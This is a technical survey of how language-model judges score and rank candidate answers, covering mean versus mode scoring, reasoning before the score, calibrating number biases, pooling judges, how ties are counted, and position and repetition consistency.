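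The program can also compare two answers' whole score distributions and prefer the answer that would more often get the higher score if it drew one score from each. This can produce circular preferences. Suppose P gets 2, 4 or 9, Q gets 1, 6 or 8, and R gets 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. P beats Q in five of the nine possible draws, Q beats R in five, and R beats P in five. All three have a mean of 5, so sorting by mean ties them.

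### How much the mean helps

Wang and colleagues compared mode and mean for four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases covered separate scores, joint scores and pairwise verdicts, each with and without written reasoning. With separate scores, the mean was more accurate in 33 of 40 cases, including 19 of the 20 without reasoning. The table gives the accuracy when judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9.

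| Judge | Reasoning first | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 60.4% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
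| Prometheus-2-7B | Yes | 64.3% | 64.6% | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | No | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Without reasoning, the smaller judges gained 7 to 10 points in accuracy from using the mean instead of the mode, and GPT-4o gained 3 or 4. Most of the gain comes from pairs that the mode leaves tied. The gain was largest on mathematics and code, where Llama's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 81.9%.

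Wang and colleagues also tried other ways to get a score from the same distributions. The "first percentile" below is the lowest score at which the cumulative probability reaches 1%, which makes it very cautious.

| Score | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Median | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
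| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 80.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| First percentile | 84.3% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

Rounding the mean removes much of its advantage, so a program should keep the decimals. Subtracting the downside spread improves results by at most 0.6 points, which is too little to matter for most uses.

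The advantage of the mean extends beyond these four judges. Liu and colleagues tested newer small models on summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translations, and the mean followed human scores more closely than the mode in most runs.

### Estimating the mean without logprobs

If the interface returns no logprobs, the program can ask for the score several times and average the replies. The typical error of the average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, where n is the number of replies. X's scores have a standard deviation of 1.76, so the typical error is 0.62 with 8 replies and 0.22 with 64. X scores above Y 40% of the time with a single reply, but only about 4% of the time with an average of eight.

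Temperature affects the average score, although it didn't matter for sorting logits. At a temperature of 1, the average approaches X's mean of 5.9. At 0.5 it approaches 6.15, at 0.2 it approaches 6.87, and at 0 every reply is 8. Many programs set a low temperature to make the judge more stable, which moves the average towards the mode.

To find out how many replies they needed, Son and colleagues scored each solution 64 times and compared averages of smaller samples with the average of all 64. With eight replies, the average difference was less than 5% of the scale for every judge, or about half a point out of ten. Eight replies are therefore enough to separate a good answer from a bad one, but perhaps not to separate two good answers.

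Averaging more replies from the judge makes the score more stable, but it can't correct a consistent bias in the judge's ratings. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a single GPT-5 judge agreed with the average human rating about as well as the average of two people did. Adding more people improved the agreement substantially, while averaging more GPT-5 ratings improved it only modestly.

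### Reasoning before the score

Many scoring prompts ask for a short explanation before the score, which narrows the judgment distribution. On RewardBench, asking for an explanation reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.82 to 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 9. For Llama, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

To see why, suppose a judge is unsure whether E's padding matters. Without reasoning, it might give E an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, for a mean of 6.8. If it first writes an explanation, nearly all the probability moves to 8 or to 5, depending on whether it writes that the padding is harmless or distracting. Either way, the distribution no longer reflects the judge's initial uncertainty, and the mean is almost the same as the mode.

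Reasoning before scoring often made the scores less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the mean, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring cases. On RewardBench, reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for Llama and 10.6 for Prometheus, both small judges, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it helped GPT-4o slightly.

These results are limited to models from 2024 that had no special training in reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried only one prompt design per setting and used a single explanation for each score. Sampling several explanations for the same answer would sometimes lead to a score of 8 and sometimes to a 5, so averaging the scores could recover much of the lost spread, but it would take more computation.

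Reasoning helped more in tests on newer models. Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79% to 90% while using less than twice the computation. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on mathematics and code, but by only one point on ordinary chat. However, these judges compared two answers and gave a written verdict. Wang and colleagues had also found that reasoning helped small judges with pairwise verdicts, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

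The benefit seems to shrink as judges get stronger. When the judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had to answer without an explanation, most became less consistent. On difficult comparisons, though, the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. The match between each judge's separate scores and its own pairwise verdicts followed the same pattern. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that also read images, found that thinking helped models with 8 billion parameters on every measure but helped larger models little. Thinking helped more with answers that have checkable steps than with open-ended ones.

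Reasoning is therefore probably worthwhile when the judge has to check a proof or program, and less so when a strong judge rates an essay. None of these later tests compared mean scores with and without reasoning, so it is still unclear how much accuracy current judges lose when their distributions narrow.

### Scores crowded at the top

Sorting by score does little to rank answers when the judge gives almost all of them a 9 or a 10. Son and colleagues saw this ceiling effect in February 2026, when they had four models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Each problem had four correct and five incorrect solutions by AI models, plus one by a human expert. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale from 1 to 10. Scores from Qwen3-30B clustered near 10, and those from Qwen3-235B did so even more.

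The scores crowded together even though the prompt already reserved 10 for solutions that were "completely correct" and rigorous. Averaging works better than stricter anchors because a solution that gets a 10 in 60 of 64 runs ranks below one that gets a 10 every time. With averages of 64 scores, a correct solution ranked above an incorrect one 69% of the time for Qwen3-235B and 71% for GPT-OSS-120B, counting ties as half. The crowding would have hurt the ranking more if the program had used one whole-number score per solution.

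Using the whole scale doesn't guarantee good scores either. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average incorrect one on only 49% of problems, while Qwen3-235B did so on 67%. The experts often wrote tersely, and the judge was prompted to treat high-level arguments as insufficient unless justified. A judge given the same instruction would probably also underrate answer A, which is correct but only one sentence long.

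The judges could also score polished but incorrect solutions too highly. Son and colleagues examined 112 incorrect solutions to which GPT-OSS-120B had given above-average scores but that did badly on another test. Of these, 71% skipped necessary steps, and 31% relied on named results without deriving them or stating their conditions.

Another test replaces the judge's opinion with a measurement. The program shows a model one candidate solution, asks it to solve related problems with known answers, and uses the share it gets right as the candidate's score. With GPT-OSS-120B, the test scored correct solutions above incorrect ones 80% of the time, up from 71%. It needs suitable related problems, though. Ordinary judge scores worked better on easier contest questions, because the model could solve the related problems whichever candidate it was shown.

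### Preferences for certain numbers

Language models are also biased towards some numbers regardless of what they are scoring. Asato and colleagues measured this by asking five small models for a random number within the score range. An unbiased model would give each number the same probability. Llama and Prometheus were biased towards the highest number, Gemma towards both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral mostly towards 1. The biases changed with the range and with the description of the scoring task.

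Their correction adds a term to the logit of each score y before the softmax:

new logit(y) = logit(y) + λ × (log U(y) − log R(y))

Here R(y) is the probability of y in the random-number test, U(y) is the equal probability that an unbiased model would give it, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, and the model picks 5 half the time and 4 a fifth of the time when asked for a random number. When scoring an answer, it gives 5 a probability of 0.55 and 4 a probability of 0.45. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the weight of 5 by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and leaves the weight of 4 unchanged. After rescaling, 5 has a probability of 0.33 and 4 has 0.67, so the mean score falls from 4.55 to 4.33.

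If every candidate's probability lies only on scores 4 and 5, the correction lowers all the means without changing their order. It can change the ranking only when the candidates' distributions cover more of the scale.

The next table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100, for the five judges. "Random numbers" is the version that includes the task description in the random-number prompt. Contextual calibration, an older method, estimates the bias by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A".

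| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |

The gains depend heavily on one model, Llama. On sentence similarity, the random-number method raised Llama's correlation from 7 to 47. Without Llama, the average gain is about 2 points instead of nearly 10, and contextual calibration does almost as well. A second older method adjusts how often the judge gives each score to match the human scores. On all four tasks, it did worse on average than no correction.

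The random-number method helped least with chatbot answers, the task closest to ranking candidates. Most judges gave most answers a 3 out of 4, although the most common human score was 4. But these judges rarely picked 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made 3 even more likely. They evidently gave so many 3s for some reason other than a preference for the number.

A developer needs human scores to set λ for such a correction and to check that the correction helps. The best λ on the development data often wasn't the best on the test data. When Asato and colleagues allowed λ values up to 10 instead of 1, the correlation for summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4.

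### Choosing the range of scores

Judges don't use all the numbers on a fine scale, which limits how well they can express small differences. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason before scoring MT-Bench answers from 1 to 99, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each and the numbers next to them 0.002 each. When the judges scored without reasoning, changing the scale from 1–9 to 1–99 lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's mean scores on RewardBench from 88.0% to 86.7% and left Llama's at 79.3%.

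No single scale works best for every judge and dataset. Liu and colleagues tested scales that start at 1 and end at 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100 in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was the best in at least one. They cite another 2026 study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5, but their own results suggest that this may not hold for a different judge or task.

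A developer with some human scores can use them to test and choose a range. In 24 combinations, Liu and colleagues chose the scoring method on one part of the data and tested it on another. The average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for mean scores on a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 on a fixed 1–10 scale. Choosing the best method with hindsight would have given 0.257. The range clearly matters, but a validation set recovers only a small part of the possible gain. Without a validation set, 1–10 is a reasonable default.

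### Pooling the distributions of several judges

Several judges can score the same answer, and a program can combine their distributions before it computes a mean. The JudgeMoE system does this with six small models. A small trained network looks at the six distributions for an answer and gives each judge j a weight αⱼ. The combined probability of score k is then proportional to

exp((1/T) × Σⱼ αⱼ log pⱼ(k))

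where pⱼ(k) is judge j's probability for that score and T is a temperature, set to 0.7. This is a weighted geometric mean, which rewards scores that all the judges consider possible. The final score is the mean of the combined distribution.

Under this formula, one judge can make a score unlikely even when the others favor it. Suppose two judges give a 5 a probability of 0.8 and a 4 a probability of 0.2, while a third gives the 5 only 0.001. With equal weights and T = 1, the combined probability of a 5 is 0.20, compared with 0.53 under an ordinary average. The trained weights are supposed to limit this effect by giving an unreliable judge little influence.

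Over ten combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE's Spearman correlation with human scores averaged 0.383, versus 0.304 for the same formula with equal weights. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, but JudgeMoE's lead over it could be chance. With six more combinations, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge in 12 of 16, by 0.039 on average, which is unlikely to be chance. Its lead over a fixed weighting based on the judges' past errors was smaller and statistically uncertain.

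The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which explains why pooling didn't help more. If m judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to ρ + (1 − ρ)/m times that of a single judge. For six judges this factor is 0.81, and an unlimited number would only lower it to 0.78.

A weak judge can also make the pool perform worse than its best member. In scoring translations from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE had a correlation of 0.04, while the best single judge reached 0.14. Liu and colleagues then kept only the two judges that had done best on validation data and retrained the weights, which raised the correlation to 0.16.

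## Ties and how they are counted

In scored rating, two candidates tie whenever the judge gives them the same whole number. Their mean scores can still break the tie. For example, suppose the judge gives E a 7 or an 8 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and A a 7 or a 6 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely score for both is 7, but their means are 7.45 and 6.6.

In direct ranking, ties arise mainly when the program gives the same rank to candidates the judge left out. The judge's written list normally allows no ties, so it doesn't show how often the judge had no preference. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves this for forced choices between two answers. If A wins half the choices, the judges may be evenly divided or may all see no difference, and the data would be the same in both cases.

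Logits almost never tie. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), verdicts and scores read from next-token probabilities tied in only 0.15% of judgments. But if two identifiers have logits of 3.01 and 3.00, the judge would pick the first over the second only 50.2% of the time. Sorting still records a preference, just as it would for a gap of 3 points.

### Judges that may answer "tie"

Many pairwise prompts offer a tie as a third verdict. Forcing a choice between two equally good or equally bad answers adds noise, which is why *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a "no preference" option. But judges also answer "tie" when they miss a real difference. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found tie rates from about 24% to more than 45% on pairs of search passages with different relevance grades, and ties were more common when the grades were closer.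 When the judges picked a winner, every model was right more than 85% of the time.

The tie rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 100 pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer was plain and fully supported, while the other had source labels and similar decoration but left out or weakened a step in the support. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs.

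When simply asked which answer they preferred, GPT-5.5 and Claude picked the plain answer nearly every time. When the prompt told the judges to ignore citations and put correctness first, Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21%. Under the strictest prompt, the three judges picked the better answer only 2 to 15% of the time, and almost all their other verdicts were ties. On another 100 pairs whose answers differed much less, people also mostly called ties, so the judges' ties there were reasonable. A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pairs people consider equal.

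Evenly split votes also produce ties. If a program has the judge compare a pair in both orders and the verdicts disagree, it usually records a tie, but the cause is often position bias. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analysed votes of four calls each, two in each order. At temperature 0, a Qwen judge produced 929 even splits. In 905 of them, all four calls had picked the candidate listed first.

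Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can settle many of these ties without more calls. If the judge gives A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the verdicts conflict but the average of 0.65 favours A. When Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using a prompt that allowed ties, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1%.

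### How much accuracy ties cost

Wang and colleagues also measured how often two answers tied on RewardBench when scored separately, and how often the right answer in those tied pairs had the higher mean score. The judges gave no explanation before scoring.

| Judge and score | Ties, scale 1–9 | Mean right on those | Ties, scale 1–99 | Mean right on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mode | 17% | 72% | 20% | 73% |
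| GPT-4o, rounded mean | 16% | 67% | 3% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mode | 35% | 69% | 24% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded mean | 26% | 64% | 7% | 61% |

Ties account for nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode. On the 1–9 scale, the two were within 0.2 points of each other on pairs where the mode didn't tie. On tied pairs, the mode gets half credit (50%), while GPT-4o's mean is right 72% of the time. GPT-4o's mode tied on 17% of pairs, so ties should put it 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points behind the mean, and the actual gap was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gap was 7.1.

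A finer scale removes most of the rounded mean's ties and raises its accuracy, from 85.2% to 86.5% for GPT-4o and from 75.0% to 78.5% for Llama. It helps the mode much less, because the most probable score is still usually a number the judge gives often, such as a multiple of 5. GPT-4o's mode tied slightly more often on the 99-point scale, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. A 1–99 scale is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of ties for a developer who can read only the written score.

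### Choosing the best of four answers

Ties matter more when a program has to pick one winner. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the program picked the highest score, choosing at random among ties. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. The measure of success was recovery:

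recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

Recovery was only 21%, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was just 0.27. The overall correlation looked better because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores). Some prompts get weak answers from every model, and a judge can detect this without identifying which of the four answers is best.

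GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. In 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all an 85, a random choice among them has an expected quality of 0.74, the same as a random choice made without the judge.

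Twenty levels should be enough to separate most sets of four answers. If GPT-5 had used the levels equally often and independently, only one pair in twenty would have tied. In a simulation by Landesberg, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. GPT-5's repeated use of the same few numbers for answers to the same prompt is probably a bigger problem than the number of levels.

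Judges with similar tie rates can differ greatly in quality, and fewer ties don't guarantee a good judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B each tied on about 60% of pairs, but recovery was 47.7% for Claude and 18.6% for Llama. On pairs without ties, Claude agreed with the reference scores 77.7% of the time and Llama 60.4%.

Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. It tied 3.9% of them, compared with 59.8% when it scored the answers separately, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But GPT-5 could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally, since its direct verdicts were 78.5% accurate where its scores tied and the reference scores didn't.

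Pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring when Landesberg tried it on sets of four answers, comparing all six pairs for each prompt. Recovery was 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 26.2% from separate scores, and 68.6% for GPT-5, compared with 79.8%. Comparing the pairs also took more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and the judge saw each pair in only one order, so position bias may have contributed. Still, the large gain on isolated pairs is not enough reason to switch to pairwise comparison for picking the best of several answers. Another option is to average repeated scores, and averaging five per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%.

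### Breaking ties

The tie-breaking rule can decide whether a judge appears useful. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of 476 financial tables into HTML and revise each result seven times. The same model scored all eight versions of each table from 0 to 100, and the program kept the highest-scoring one. Nearly half the pairs of differing versions received the same score.

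Kim measured recovery relative to the first version instead of a random one, so a negative figure means that always keeping the first version would have worked better.

| Rule for tied versions | Recovery | Compared with choosing any version at random |
|---|---|---|
| Take the earliest | −33.2% | Better |
| Choose at random | −74.4% | No clear difference |
| Take the latest | −96.4% | Worse |

The judge's scores are identical in all three rows. Quality tended to fall with each revision, so breaking ties in favor of the earliest version helps even if the scores are meaningless. The same problem occurs in search. If tied passages stay in their input order, a judge that gave every passage the same score would reproduce the first search stage's ranking and seem accurate.

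Removing the ties would not have made this judge's rankings accurate. Other judges tied on as few as 6.4% of pairs, but their rankings had almost no correlation with true quality, or a negative one.

Random tie-breaking avoids favouring the input order, but the winner can change from run to run. On long lists, the effect on the whole ranking may be small. *Street-Level AI* (2025) ranked households by their scores on assessment tools and broke the ties at random ten times. For each tool, every pair of the resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.98. However, when the task is to choose one answer out of four, randomly breaking a tie for first place can still change which answer is chosen.

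Breaking ties by a trait such as length is riskier. When Landesberg adjusted the judges' scores using answer length, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but agreement with the reference scores on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. For an evaluation, averaging over all possible tie-breaks is better. If three answers share first place, each counts as the winner one third of the time.

### Measuring accuracy when there are ties

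Suppose two judges rank the five ice answers, and the human order is again C > E > A > B > D. The coarse judge gives C, E and A an 8 and B and D a 3. It gets six pairs right and ties the other four. The fine judge writes C > A > E > D > B, which gets eight pairs right and two wrong.

| Measure | Coarse judge | Fine judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tied pairs dropped | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy, half credit for ties | 80% | 80% |
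| Accuracy, ties counted as wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Chance of picking C, ties broken at random | 33% | 100% |
| Chance of picking C, ties broken in prompt order | 0% | 100% |

Depending on the measure, either judge can win, or they can come out equal. The two versions of Kendall's tau differ only in what they divide by:

tau-a = (right − wrong) / all pairs

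tau-b = (right − wrong) / √(pairs the judge doesn't tie × pairs people don't tie)

For the coarse judge, tau-a is 6/10 and tau-b is 6/√(6 × 10). Tau-b therefore penalises ties less than tau-a does.

Dropping tied pairs raises a judge's measured accuracy if it tends to tie on difficult ones. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 was right on 67.6% of untied pairs, but its accuracy was only 55.2% with half credit for ties. Some papers count ties as correct. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports "lenient" agreement, calculated this way, as high as 92.6%, while its strict figures are far lower. Half credit gives the accuracy expected if ties are broken at random, so it suits a program that must return a full ranking.

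But half credit makes little sense when people also consider two answers equal, because a judge that correctly calls a tie gets only half a point. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studies this problem in automatic scoring of translations and gives an example with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The accuracy in the last column counts a pair as correct if both sets of scores put it in the same order or both tie it.

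| Automatic scores | Tau-a | Tau-b | Accuracy with credit for correct ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 93% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 60% |

The scores in the top row have only one pair wrong, the two best items. The scores in the bottom row order that pair correctly but also rank the four equal items as if they differed. Tau-a is higher for the bottom row, tau-b is nearly the same for both, and the accuracy is much higher for the top row.

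Giving credit for correct ties disadvantages methods that almost never tie, such as first-token ranking and mean scores. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat score differences below a threshold as ties and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This correction can't be applied to direct ranking, because a written ranking has no score differences to compare with a threshold.

Tau-b is also undefined when a judge gives every candidate the same score, because the formula becomes 0/0. Evaluation programs usually leave such questions out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one translation metric's scores to a few levels, its average tau-b rose a lot, because many of the hardest cases now had all their scores tied and were left out. Tau-a is 0 for these questions, so they stay in the average.

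## How far rankings change with presentation order and repetition

A judge can rank the same answers differently across two runs because it gives different outputs for an identical prompt, which is a failure of repetition consistency, or because the order of the candidates changed, which is a failure of permutation consistency. These need separate tests because a judge that always picks the answer listed first would pass a repetition test, even though its verdict changes whenever the answers swap places.

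Take E and A from the ice example, and suppose a program asks for ten verdicts in each order:

| Order in the prompt | E wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| E first | 10 | 0 |
| A first | 3 | 7 |

*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge as repetition consistent on an ordered pair if all n repeated calls return the same winner. The judge is permutation consistent if all 2n calls, n in each order, return the same winner. Here the judge is repetition consistent with E first but not with A first, so it isn't permutation consistent.

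Both definitions get stricter as n grows. If every call independently has a 98% chance of naming the same winner, 24 calls all agree only 62% of the time. A figure based on 24 calls therefore can't be compared with one based on a single swap.

A less strict measure is the flip rate, the share of calls that don't return the most common verdict. In the example, it is 0% with E first and 30% with A first.

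Many studies swap the candidates once and count how often the winner changes. Some of those changes are only noise, so the swap needs a baseline of repeated calls. Let p be the chance that E wins when listed first, and q the chance that it wins when listed second:

disagreement between two calls in different orders = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement between two calls in the same order = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

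The first rate minus the second is (p − q)², which is zero unless the order matters. With p = 1 and q = 0.3, the rates are 70% and 21%, and the difference is 0.7² = 0.49, or 49 percentage points.

Answers can change even when the same prompt is repeated, so a change after reordering isn't always caused by the order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions, and for two of them, reordering the options changed the answers about as often as repeating the prompt did. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that order mattered more than repetition for JEV, a model that compared pairs of political statements. Repeating 493 comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set of questions and 8.5% in another, so noise explains little of the order effect.

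For whole lists, the normalised Kendall tau distance can replace the flip rate. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, ranked the same passages from many starting orders and averaged the distance over all pairs of resulting rankings. The subtraction works here too, because the distance is the share of answer pairs that two rankings order differently. With five answers, five rotations (ABCDE, BCDEA and so on) put every answer in every position. But rotations keep most neighbours together, so random shuffles are better for testing whether an answer looks worse after a strong one.

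### Why temperature zero removes neither

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1. The average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most verdicts were stable, and a few were split almost evenly. The order of the answers was random in each trial, so these rates mix noise with order effects.

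Hosted models sometimes give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though the judge should always take the most probable token at that setting. Pradeep and colleagues averaged six runs of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 because of this variation, while their own RankZephyr gave the same list every time. Yagubyan also found that temperature zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it, and lists batching, reduced numerical precision and floating-point rounding as possible causes.

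Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different logits. The order may change when a server processes a request in a batch with others. This matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but long reasoning from a judge contains many near-ties, and one different word can change everything after it.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove position bias, because the bias is systematic rather than random, and it can make the bias look worse. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. Two calls will then pick different winners 48% of the time when the order stays the same and 52% of the time when it is swapped. At temperature zero the judge always picks the first answer, so those rates become 0% and 100%. A developer who tested only repetition would think the judge had become reliable.

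In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but were among the judges most affected by the position of the answers.

### Bias in both directions

Vardasbi and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency for three unnamed models. One data set contained pairs of search passages with clearly different relevance grades, and the other four contained pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each model judged every pair up to 12 times in each order, at a temperature of 0.1.

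Permutation consistency ranged from 23.9% to 79.8% of pairs. The table shows six of the 15 combinations, including both extremes.

| Model and data set | Permutation consistent | Favours the first item | Favours the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2, search passages | 79.8% | 15.2% | 5.0% |
| Model 1, search passages | 72.6% | 3.0% | 24.4% |
| Model 3, Truthy-DPO | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| Model 2, Py-DPO | 55.7% | 22.9% | 21.4% |
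| Model 1, Emerton-DPO | 37.1% | 30.3% | 32.6% |
| Model 3, Emerton-DPO | 23.9% | 63.2% | 12.9% |

Model 1 favoured the first answer in 30.3% of the Emerton pairs and the last in 32.6%. An average over the data set would show almost no bias, even though order affected nearly two-thirds of the pairs. Telling the judge to distrust the first answer, or subtracting a fixed amount from its score, would reduce the bias in some of these pairs and increase it in others.

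In all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and the data set, the judge gave the same verdict every time in at least one of the two presentation orders. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the judge's preference and its position bias reinforce each other in one order and conflict in the other.

Invented logits can illustrate how this could work. Suppose the judge's preference for E adds 2 to E's logit, and being listed first adds 3 to either answer's logit. With E first, E leads by 5 and wins 99.3% of calls, so 12 calls all agree 92% of the time. With A first, E trails by 1 and wins 27% of calls, so 12 calls almost never all agree.

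If being first were worth 8, each order would give a stable verdict but for a different winner, so a stable verdict isn't necessarily correct. The low temperature probably also contributed to the stability, since dividing logits by 0.1 makes every lead ten times larger. The next section describes how programs use this stability to stop repeating early.

### Newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer listed first. Each pair from MT-Bench appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge that called no ties would score 0. The table shows nine of the 21 judges.

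| Judge | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

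Opposite biases cancel in this measure, so a judge with a low score may still be biased. Model 1, for example, would score only about 1 point on the Emerton pairs, close to the best judges in the table.

A judge that shows little position bias on one task may also still show it on another. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost unbiased on MT-Bench but showed one of the most visible position effects on this task. When it was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time, as judged by a second model. It was evidently able to find these flaws, but the order of the designs affected whether it did.

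Claude Haiku 4.5 also behaved very differently on another task, comparing summaries in *BayesJudge*. Its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of them it chose the summary listed last both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent cases, and it chose the last summary in 68 and the first in 38.

Order seems to matter less when one option is clearly right. In *Maya a1* (2026), Google's gemma4-31b changed its answer on at most 2.4% of easy classification items when the options rotated through every position. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in a law-school admission test, which changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers.

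The LSAT study attributes the small models' changes to randomness because shuffling corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. However, position biases in opposite directions could produce the same balance. Repeating the unshuffled test would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

Checking for a position flip normally takes two calls per pair. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to predict flips from a judge's internal activations during a single call, which would let a program repeat only the doubtful comparisons. Most hosted judges don't give access to these activations, so the method can't be used with them.

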